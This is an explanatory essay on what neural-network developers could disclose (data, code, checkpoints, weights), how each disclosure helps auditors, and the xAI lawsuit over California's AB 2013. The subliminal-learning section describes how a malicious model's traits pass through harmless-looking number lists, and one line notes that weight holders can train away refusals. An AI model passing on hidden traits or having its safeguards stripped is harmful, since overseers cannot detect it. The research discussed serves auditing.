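# What Developers Could Disclose About a Neural Network, and What Each Disclosure Explains

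## How a neural network is made and what each step leaves behind

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they determine what it computes. To set the weights, a developer starts with random values, runs many examples through the network, and uses an optimisation procedure to adjust the weights a little after each batch so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights, and a person who read them all would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves.

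This makes disclosure harder than it is for ordinary software, where the source code determines what the program does and is also a readable account of it. The developer of a neural network instead has many artefacts, meaning things produced while building the model that could be handed to someone else: data, training code, copies of the weights from different dates, logs, test results, and documents for outsiders. These artefacts explain different things, and some are very valuable to a rival.

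### One language model, from text to release

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how a language model with 32 billion weights was made, from collecting web pages to final testing. The model is one of the few that are fully open, so anyone can inspect the artefacts.

The developers first collected text from web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. After cleaning, they had a pool of 9 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from this pool, repeating some of the better documents. This step leaves behind the pool, the mix, and the code that produced the mix from the pool. Someone who sees only the pool has to guess which documents the network was trained on and how often each was repeated.

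They also had to choose the architecture, or layout, of the network. They used a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which the processing of each token can draw on the tokens before it. In three of every four layers, it can draw on only the most recent 4,096 tokens, which keeps running costs down. The artefact from this step is a piece of code.

First-stage training, or pretraining, took most of the time. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the optimisation procedure then corrects the weights. The main run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and lasted about nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. The developers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, and logs of measurements such as the prediction error. Two shorter stages followed. One used text weighted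 towards maths, code and question answering. For this stage, the developers ran two trainings of 100 billion tokens each side by side and merged the resulting weights. The other stage used 100 billion tokens, including many long documents.

The resulting model could continue a text but was not yet an assistant. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained it on prompts paired with good answers. In preference tuning, they trained it on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems, many with answers a program could check, and training strengthened whatever had led to successful attempts.

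The data for these later stages is tiny compared with the web text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by a separate team that followed the same recipe, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. For an earlier model in the family, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pretraining data, 939,000 fine-tuning examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 reinforcement-learning samples. These small datasets have a large effect on how the model treats its users, so a developer who describes only the web text leaves out important information.

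Later training also produces failed and discarded attempts. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of these stages several times because, as they acknowledge, there is too little theory to predict good settings. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about half a day testing, merging and choosing models. Few developers publish anything about the runs they discard.

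The team ran tests throughout. They used scores from small trial models to choose between data mixes, and held back a few benchmarks until the models were finished. Testing left behind the questions, the code that runs them, the raw outputs and the scores. At release the team added the final weights and a long technical report. The large model took about 56 days from start to finish, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That figure excludes the research behind the recipe. The team did that research on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, so part of the explanation for the large model is in the records of smaller ones.

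### Weights as the output of a function

The whole process fits into one line:

W = T(D, A, C, s)

Here W is the final weights, D is the training data, A is the architecture, C is the training code with its settings, s is the random seed, and T is the act of training. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the training data.

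Real training happens in stages, each starting from the weights the last one left. Stage k is then

Wₖ = Tₖ(Wₖ₋₁, Dₖ, A, Cₖ, sₖ)

with W₀ random. A developer who releases only the final weights has released the last link of this chain. With the intermediate links an outsider can see which stage changed what. The researchers behind *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with three base models whose developers had published a checkpoint after every later stage.

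The formula simplifies what happens in practice. C has to describe what the developers did, which can differ from what they planned. For Olmo, the learning rate followed a schedule designed for 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped the run at 5.5 trillion, so the rate ended at 6.21 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the planned 6 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is trivial, but anyone repeating the run from the plan alone would get different weights. In reinforcement learning, part of D comes from the model itself, since it trains on its own attempts. Large clusters also add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which slightly changes the rounding, so identical inputs may not produce identical weights unless the developer takes special care.

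A more serious difficulty is that changing only s, with the same data and procedure, can yield many models that behave differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose, for example, that a very small network decides on loans from two facts about an applicant, income and time in the current job, each coded +1 if high and −1 if low. It multiplies income by a weight w₁ and job time by a weight w₂, adds the results, and approves the loan if the total is positive. In the training data, everyone with a high income had also been in their job for a long time and repaid, while everyone with a low income was new to their job and defaulted.

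The two inputs are equal in every example, so each step of ordinary gradient descent, the standard optimisation procedure, changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. The difference between their starting values, which the seed determines, therefore stays the same throughout training. Suppose one seed starts the weights at (1, 0), another starts them at (0, 1), and training adds 0.5 to each weight.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
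|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| High income, long in the job | +2, approve | +2, approve |
| Low income, new in the job | −2, refuse | −2, refuse |
| High income, new in the job | +1, approve | −1, refuse |

The two models agree on every case in the data and on any test drawn from similar people, but they disagree about the first applicant who breaks the pattern. Someone with complete and genuine copies of D, A and C still cannot tell which model the bank is using. The weights would identify the model immediately, but they would not show that the bank's preference for income over job time came from a random number and has no support in the data.

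*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differ between language models that differ only in seed. The models start out alike because they all give nearly equal probability to every token. They then converge sharply, diverge sharply and, in the last phase, slowly converge again, but only if they are large enough. Agreement comes sooner and more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words, though most disputes about a model's output would be about content words.

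Averages appear steadier across training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs and found language modelling largely stable across seeds. All the models scored no better than chance on the hardest tests, though, so the runs reveal little about differences between capable models on difficult questions. Results for a single person are less stable. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025), which deals with models trained on different samples of data, notes that it is often trivial to build a model that performs almost identically to another except on one individual. An auditor who wants an average error rate can therefore probably ignore the seed, but a person contesting one decision probably can't. Nobody knows whether the largest commercial models would agree with versions trained from other seeds, since finding out would mean paying for the training again.

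### What outsiders ask, and who they are

Model 2's weights and architecture show how it computed the applicant's refusal. It counted job time three times as much as income. A network with billions of weights also contains the explanation of how it computes an output, but that explanation is far harder to extract.

She could also ask why training produced a model like this. To find out, she needs the data, the code and settings, the seed, and ideally some checkpoints. From these she would learn that the data never separated the two facts and that chance determined what was left open.

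Or she could ask whether the bank acted responsibly, but the artefacts described so far would help her little with that. She would need to know, for example, whether anyone tested the model on people with good incomes and new jobs, or whether somebody trained a second copy, saw it disagree with the first, and shipped the first anyway. The evidence is in test results, logs, abandoned runs and internal documents. A developer can act responsibly and still end up with a bad model, or be careless and get a good one by luck, so she can't judge the bank's conduct just from how the model works.

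The effects of a disclosure also depend on who receives it, and a published artefact reaches all of the groups described here. People affected by a model mostly care about one output, or about whether their own writing went into the data. Auditors, who examine the system on someone's behalf, can use nearly every artefact and can sign a confidentiality agreement. Regulators care more about conduct and may have the power to demand evidence of it. Competitors can use a disclosed data mix or set of training settings to skip the months of experiments it took to find. People who want to misuse a model have little interest in its documentation but a lot in its weights, because anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals.

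There are ways of letting someone in that fall short of publication. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the vocabulary that most of the later discussion uses:

- Black-box access lets the outsider choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, for instance the probabilities behind each choice of word or the activity of some neurons.
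- White-box access covers the full system: the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers on the way to an output), the gradients (how the output would shift if a weight or an input shifted slightly), and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and deployed the system, such as methods, source code, documentation, settings, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests.

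The first three form a scale, and the last is separate from it. In terms of the formula, white-box access gives an auditor W and A, while outside-the-box access can give D, C and the history. According to Casper and colleagues' tally of techniques, an auditor needs more than the weights to evaluate the training data and more than the paperwork to query the model. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy the weights.

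In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit if performance is all one wants to verify, and source code alone does reveal little about what a trained network will do. But the claim doesn't address the questions about origin and conduct. Even on performance, an auditor limited to queries has to guess where to look, because there are too many possible inputs to test.

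### Two attempts at a full list

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest existing inventory of artefacts. The framework was designed to stop companies from calling a model "open source" when they had released little besides its weights. It distinguishes two things that people often confuse when they use the word "open": completeness, which is about the artefacts a developer has released, and openness, which is about whether the licences let people use them freely. The current version, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), has 17 components in three classes, each including everything in the one before.

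| Class | Components it adds | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Use, modify and fine-tune the model; build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Training, validation and testing code; inference code (which runs the finished model); evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training process; check benchmark claims |
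| I, Open Science Model | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate checkpoints with log files; model metadata (optional) | Audit from end to end; explore the data; reproduce a similar model |

A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card does the same for a dataset. White and colleagues concede that a Class III release lacks what an outsider would need to confirm all the developer's claims. Only a Class I release includes the training data, which they say is the element developers most often withhold, because most pretraining text is under copyright and the developer has no right to license it. Their framework therefore accepts datasets under any licence or none, as long as they are released.

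Even a Class I release is meant only to let others reproduce "a similar model", which, as the loan example shows, may treat a particular person differently. The list also has no component for runs that the developer started and gave up, or for the discussions that led to a release. A developer can therefore earn the top class and leave the question of conduct only partly answered. Developers also declare their own class, which others may dispute but no central authority assigns.

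The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets different requirements in its Open Source AI Definition, which Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) dates to 28 October 2024. The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list any data that others can obtain, free or for a fee.

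The Initiative explained the weaker rule when it released Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition for comment. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid sharing it. Privacy rules protect data such as health records, and much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections. A rule that ignored these obstacles would exclude, for example, any model trained on hospital data. Still, the same draft describes data that anyone can reshare as the best way to let users study a system. For data that nobody can share, it says only that a description lets users study some of the system's biases. The Initiative concedes in its reviewing checklist that when datasets are missing, a reviewer has to extrapolate from the documents to decide whether a release qualifies. "Substantially equivalent" has the same problem as "similar", because the two loan models are equivalent by any test on ordinary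 applicants.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None included the data recipe that the definition requires, so none meets even the weaker rule. Complete releases do exist, but they aren't the models most people download. In the introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for a release with weights, data and training code.

### What companies disclose now

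The best measurement of company practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (foundation models are large general-purpose models of the kind described above). In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the size of the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. Seven companies filled in a report. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents and used an AI agent as a second check. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. This December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026, and the models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now old.

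The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14.

The drop of about 17 points overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the index and the set of companies scored also changed. Only nine of the hundred indicators carried over unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and those four did badly. Nobody can say how much of the drop came from these changes and how much from behaviour, but some of it certainly came from behaviour. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computation its training had used, but did not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own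 website, adds that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

Companies scored poorly on data and computing, earning on average 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use the model, and 26% for computing resources. Eight of the thirteen earned no points on data properties, so they did not disclose even the size of their dataset. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions its model was tested on, so a high benchmark score could partly reflect memorized answers. In terms of the formula, companies disclosed little about D and not much more about C. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model. The five developers that release W outscored the other eight on average, but a company can publish its weights and disclose little else. DeepSeek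 and Alibaba both let anyone download their weights, and they scored 32 and 26.

Wan and colleagues think companies disclose little about data and computation because they face copyright lawsuits and want to keep an advantage over rivals. But on the 34 indicators for how a model is made, IBM earned every point while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and they take that range as a sign that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. That conclusion may be hasty, because the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers presumably ask where the data came from before signing a contract, while a company with a hundred million chatbot users doesn't face that demand from its customers.

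## Training data, from a summary to the full corpus

Disclosures about training data range from a paragraph on the developer's website to a complete release like the one that came with Olmo. A public summary names broad kinds of data, such as web pages, licensed news and conversations with users. A datasheet is a longer document about one dataset that explains how people collected it, what they filtered out and what they know to be missing. A search tool lets outsiders look up phrases in the data without giving them the files. A developer can also release a sample of the documents or the full corpus.

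| Disclosure | What an outsider can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether the developer trained on its users' conversations | Whether one particular novel was in the data |
| Datasheet | What the developer meant to filter out | Whether the filter caught it |
| Search tool | Whether a given sentence occurs in the data, and in which documents | What is in the data that nobody thought to look up |
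| Sample | Roughly what share of the text is in Polish | Whether a very rare kind of document occurs at all |
| Whole corpus | How many of a benchmark's questions the model trained on | Which documents made the model give a certain answer |

Someone with the whole corpus can in principle check everything in the middle column. Connecting billions of documents to one answer is a separate and much harder problem.

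### From a data choice to a behaviour

The simplest explanation training data can provide is that a model had no chance to learn something. The loan network could not learn how people with high incomes and new jobs repay their debts, because its training data included no such people.

Sometimes the developer creates the gap on purpose. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. An outsider who saw only the 81% could not tell whether Moonshot had trained a weaker model or deliberately limited this one's hacking ability, but a one-sentence disclosure of the filtering answers that question without access to the corpus.

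The sentence is convincing because it comes with a comparison of training with and without the material. But the material accounts for only nine and a half points. Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, so most of the improvement came from something the filter didn't remove, perhaps ordinary programming text.

Outsiders can rarely make such a comparison, because it requires training the model twice. They can instead search the training data for the words of an answer, or estimate how much each training example contributed to that answer.

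### Searching the data for an answer's words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that links the answers of the Olmo models to their training data. For the largest model it covered at the time, that meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples from the later stages of training. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps a stretch only if it lies within one sentence and isn't part of a longer match.
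2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match. Long matches and unusual words give low products, and the tool keeps the lowest, about one match for every twenty tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each of these matches.
4. It merges matches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the user's question and the answer as a whole, using a standard formula from keyword search.

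The tool uses an index for the first step, because reading through the data for every possible stretch would take far too long. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match beginning at a certain word of the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that word to the end of the answer would go in this list. That whole text is almost never in the data, but the entry just before or just after that place shares the longest opening with it, so one lookup is enough. The tool does this for every word of the answer at once. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took about four and a half seconds.

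A match proves that the model trained on those words in that order. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is right. In one of their examples, Olmo solved a competition maths problem, and one line of its solution calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The tool found the same line in the fine-tuning data. The match doesn't show whether Olmo memorised the line or did the calculation and wrote it the usual way.

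The lack of a match proves even less, since the tool misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each changed name breaks the match in two, leaving short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

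Matches may also fall outside the part of an answer that a reader wants to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgments by an Olmo model. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself, presumably in part because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it. Even so, a person who wants to contest a decision would find hardly any sources for the decision itself.

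### Estimating the influence of one example

Suppose a model makes a false statement about someone, and she suspects that one news article is to blame. The direct test is to remove the article, train again, and see whether the model still makes the statement. Nobody can afford to do this for every document. Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers adopted in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

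influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, q is the output in question, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) gives, for each weight, how much the error on z would change if that weight moved slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the average training error curves upward as the weights move away from their final values. A large positive result means the model would have been worse at producing q without z.

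A network with two weights shows the effect of H. Let the gradient for q be (1, 1), the gradient for article A be (2, 0), and the gradient for article B be (0, 1). If we ignore H and multiply each article's gradient by q's, A scores 2 and B scores 1. Now suppose the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. A scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and B scores 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so B has four times the influence of A. This is because the rest of the data constrains the second weight much less than the first, so a single article can change it more.

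For a model with 32 billion weights, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers replace it with something simpler. The crudest method leaves H out. Better methods keep part of its structure, but they need at least one extra pass through the training data they examine. The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, and developers usually stop before that. Even the exact quantity the formula is meant to estimate changes when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.

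Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the approximations find the right examples. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a corpus, then trained one small model on the full corpus and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences had probably taught it. The researchers then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores belonged to the removed set.

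The best results were for a grammatical pattern with "there" ("there are few cars" is grammatical but "there are all cars" is not), where up to 86% of the top ten were right. For pronouns like "himself", at most 30% were right, although a plain keyword search, which doesn't use the model, got every one right. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, at most 35% were right. In the Wikipedia tests with one of the better methods, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, Paris or France, and 19% mentioned both.

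These figures make the methods look worse than they are. Many of the "wrong" sentences were relevant in another way, because a model can learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". The models' knowledge of a fact was also spread across many sentences. Deleting the sentences that supported the facts removed fewer than half of the facts the models had learned, perhaps because the filters missed some sentences or because a model can often guess. So the woman with the false statement may be looking for a single source that doesn't exist, because hundreds of articles each contributed a little.

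The models in this test were tiny by current standards and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier test on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. They suspect the scores reflect more abstract relationships in larger models, which would make the scores more interesting to scientists but harder to use in a dispute.

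The only real way to check an influence score is to retrain the model, which takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for small models, where removing the most influential sentences hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 processor-hours. A single retraining of the large Olmo model would take well over a million.

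The methods also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and not report the others. Either a company accused of copying a book or the book's author could do this. An auditor should therefore commit to a method before seeing any scores.

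### What inspection of an open dataset found

The most important discovery so far in an open dataset was suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, though this had little to do with explaining any particular output. A German non-profit released the dataset in 2022. It lists about 5.85 billion images on the web with their captions, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries, which he found without having to look at the pictures. He narrowed the search using LAION's published scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe, then used software to compare digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand cases.

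LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

No summary or datasheet would have revealed the images, because the people who compiled the dataset did not know which ones they were. A random sample would probably have missed them too, even if the developer drew it honestly and an auditor checked it carefully. If a fraction p of the entries has some property, a random sample of n entries includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, so a sample of 100,000 would have had roughly a 5% chance of containing any.

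Even so, the discovery explains little about what the image generators do. Thiel thought the images probably had some influence, but he noted that a model can combine what it learned separately about children and about sex. Finding something in the data shows what the developer trained the model on, which matters a great deal for judging the developer's conduct. Showing how that data affected the model requires separate evidence.

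Thiel also knew what he was looking for and had a list of fingerprints to compare against. Nobody reads a whole corpus. Glancing at one document per second, day and night, a person would need about a hundred years to get through Olmo's training data.

### Data that looks harmless

Even reading all the training data might not help. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data in which no reader would notice it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fresh copy named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

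In a second, more worrying experiment, the number lists came from a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on these lists still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, versus less than 1% for the comparison models. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the trait seems to pass through details in the lists that affect only models closely related to the first.

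Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that researchers also found it in two small open-weight models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If that's right, the risk is lower for developers who train all the weights. But the researchers could study only open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It's therefore unclear whether their explanation covers the models in which the effect was most reliable.

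For an auditor, the experiments mean that a dataset's origin can matter more than its contents. An auditor would find nothing suspicious in the lists of numbers, however closely they were inspected, and the only useful fact about them is which model wrote them. Developers now use a lot of text written by other models, so a good datasheet would name those models.

Model multiplicity sets a further limit, even for an auditor who has the whole corpus and fully understands it.

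### What a rival could use

Rivals gain little from a list that names the public web, Wikipedia and public code, because they already use all of these. The mixing proportions are more useful to them, because they spare a rival the trial runs needed to find them. Filters are probably at least as useful, because anyone can download a web crawl, but deciding what to throw away takes skill.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, has put the strongest case for treating even a list of sources as valuable. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and the methods it uses to clean them. It gives the example of legal data. Every developer might use the courts' own websites, but one that also thought of a less obvious source would have an advantage, and would lose it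 as soon as rivals read the name. Knowing the sizes, xAI argues, would help rivals work out what they lack.

The example is fair, but it applies only to some sources. A source is worth hiding only if it is both obscure and available to others, because rivals already have the famous sources and can't get the exclusive ones. xAI owns the social network X, for instance, so naming X as a source would hardly help a rival obtain its posts.

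Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, distinguishes a secret from the general fact that it exists. If xAI has invented a rule for choosing documents, it can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. Similarly, someone who knew only the size of each dataset in Olmo's pool would not know the recipe for the mix.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

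A California law made this dispute concrete. Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, obliges developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a summary of their training data. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The text, available in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), sets out twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
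- the number of data points, for which general ranges are enough, and their types
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- any cleaning or processing, and the purpose of it
- when the developer collected the data and when it first used it
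- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated

AB 2013 exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, points out that it has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas another California law, SB 53, lets developers redact them from the safety documents they publish. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose the information that matters most for explaining a model, including the mixing proportions, the filters themselves and, if they used synthetic data, which model produced it.

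xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short summary which, it said, gave away no secrets. Its trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. Since publication destroys a secret, xAI argues that California is taking its property and paying nothing. It lists its precautions, such as confidentiality agreements and time limits on employees' access, to show that it treats the information as secret.

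xAI argues that the law violates its right to free speech, because forcing a company to publish something compels it to speak. xAI also claims that the law is unconstitutionally vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" or specify how detailed a high-level summary has to be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives his reasons. He accepted that xAI could bring the case and that datasets might be trade secrets in principle. But xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique, or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him on the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".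 He was also unpersuaded that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

A company in xAI's position has a real difficulty, because describing a secret in a public lawsuit reveals it. But courts can keep such details confidential, and xAI's own motion cites an order that protects training data in a case against OpenAI.

The free-speech claim went better for xAI. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that American courts have three tests for laws of this kind. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. The lightest test applies to some commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws pass it. Under the middle test, the state must have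 a substantial interest, and the law must advance it directly without going further than necessary.

Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. That ruled out strict scrutiny, and he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has used the most lenient test only in cases about misleading advertising. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he thought it was too early to say whether California demands more disclosure than it needs, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

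xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal is only about whether to suspend it, so a ruling need not settle the constitutional questions. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could still endanger other disclosure laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

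So far the case has produced little evidence that publishing a summary harms a developer's business. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2026) points out that xAI has already complied without apparent harm. xAI's compliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because xAI wrote its summary to reveal nothing valuable and objects to the fuller one that California might demand. But if the state accepts a summary as general as the one on xAI's website, xAI has lost nothing.

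The summaries published so far are very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad kinds, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings would at best learn a source and a period to look into.

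This weakens one of the arguments in the law's favour. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports on a brief by AI researchers and two organisations, who warn that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material, bias, and benchmark questions that the model was trained on. They are right that outsiders can't reliably detect these problems from a model's outputs, but a summary wouldn't reveal most of them either. For instance, checking whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data requires a search tool or the corpus. A summary is more useful for simple questions of policy, such as whether a company trains on its customers' conversations.

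### Copyright and privacy

Besides competition, developers may keep training data secret because disclosure can expose them to copyright claims. A summary under AB 2013 must state whether the data includes copyrighted material, and a rights-holder who sees a "yes" next to a named source knows where to start looking. With a search tool, an author can paste in a paragraph and get back the document that contains it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material in the data easier to find. They also note that any developer could run such a tool on its own data. Users would see only excerpts, usually 80 tokens around each match or 500 if they ask for more, though a patient user could piece together much of a document from them.

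Publishing the full corpus redistributes everything in it. A home address on an obscure web page becomes part of a file that thousands of people download, and the person who lives there can no longer get it taken down. Withholding the corpus avoids this harm, although outsiders can sometimes recover pieces of the data from the model's weights.

This penalises openness. LAION had to withdraw its dataset in public because anyone could search it, while companies that collected images from the same web and kept their lists private may well have had the same pictures, and no outsider could check. Publication did lead to a cleaner dataset, but LAION could not remove the links from copies that people had already downloaded, or change the models they had trained.

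## Architecture, code and training settings

Copyright and privacy are smaller obstacles to disclosing how a developer built and trained a network, because the developer usually wrote that part itself. What people often call "the source code" includes parts that explain very different amounts. The law firm Bristows, in its slide *Building blocks (or moving parts) of an AI system*, separates the code that defines the architecture, the code that runs the finished model, and the code and methods used to train it. Within the training code, the settings and the objective deserve separate treatment. The settings are numbers such as the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples the network sees between adjustments) and the schedule (how the learning rate changes during the run). The objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, so it determines what counts as a mistake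 and how serious each mistake is.

The loan network has all five:

| | In the loan network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two inputs, a weight for each, and a sum | The values of the weights |
| Inference code | Turns an application form into +1s and −1s and approves any total above zero | How the bank arrived at the weights |
| Training code | Compares each total with what the borrower did and adjusts both weights | The size of the adjustments, and which borrowers are in the data |
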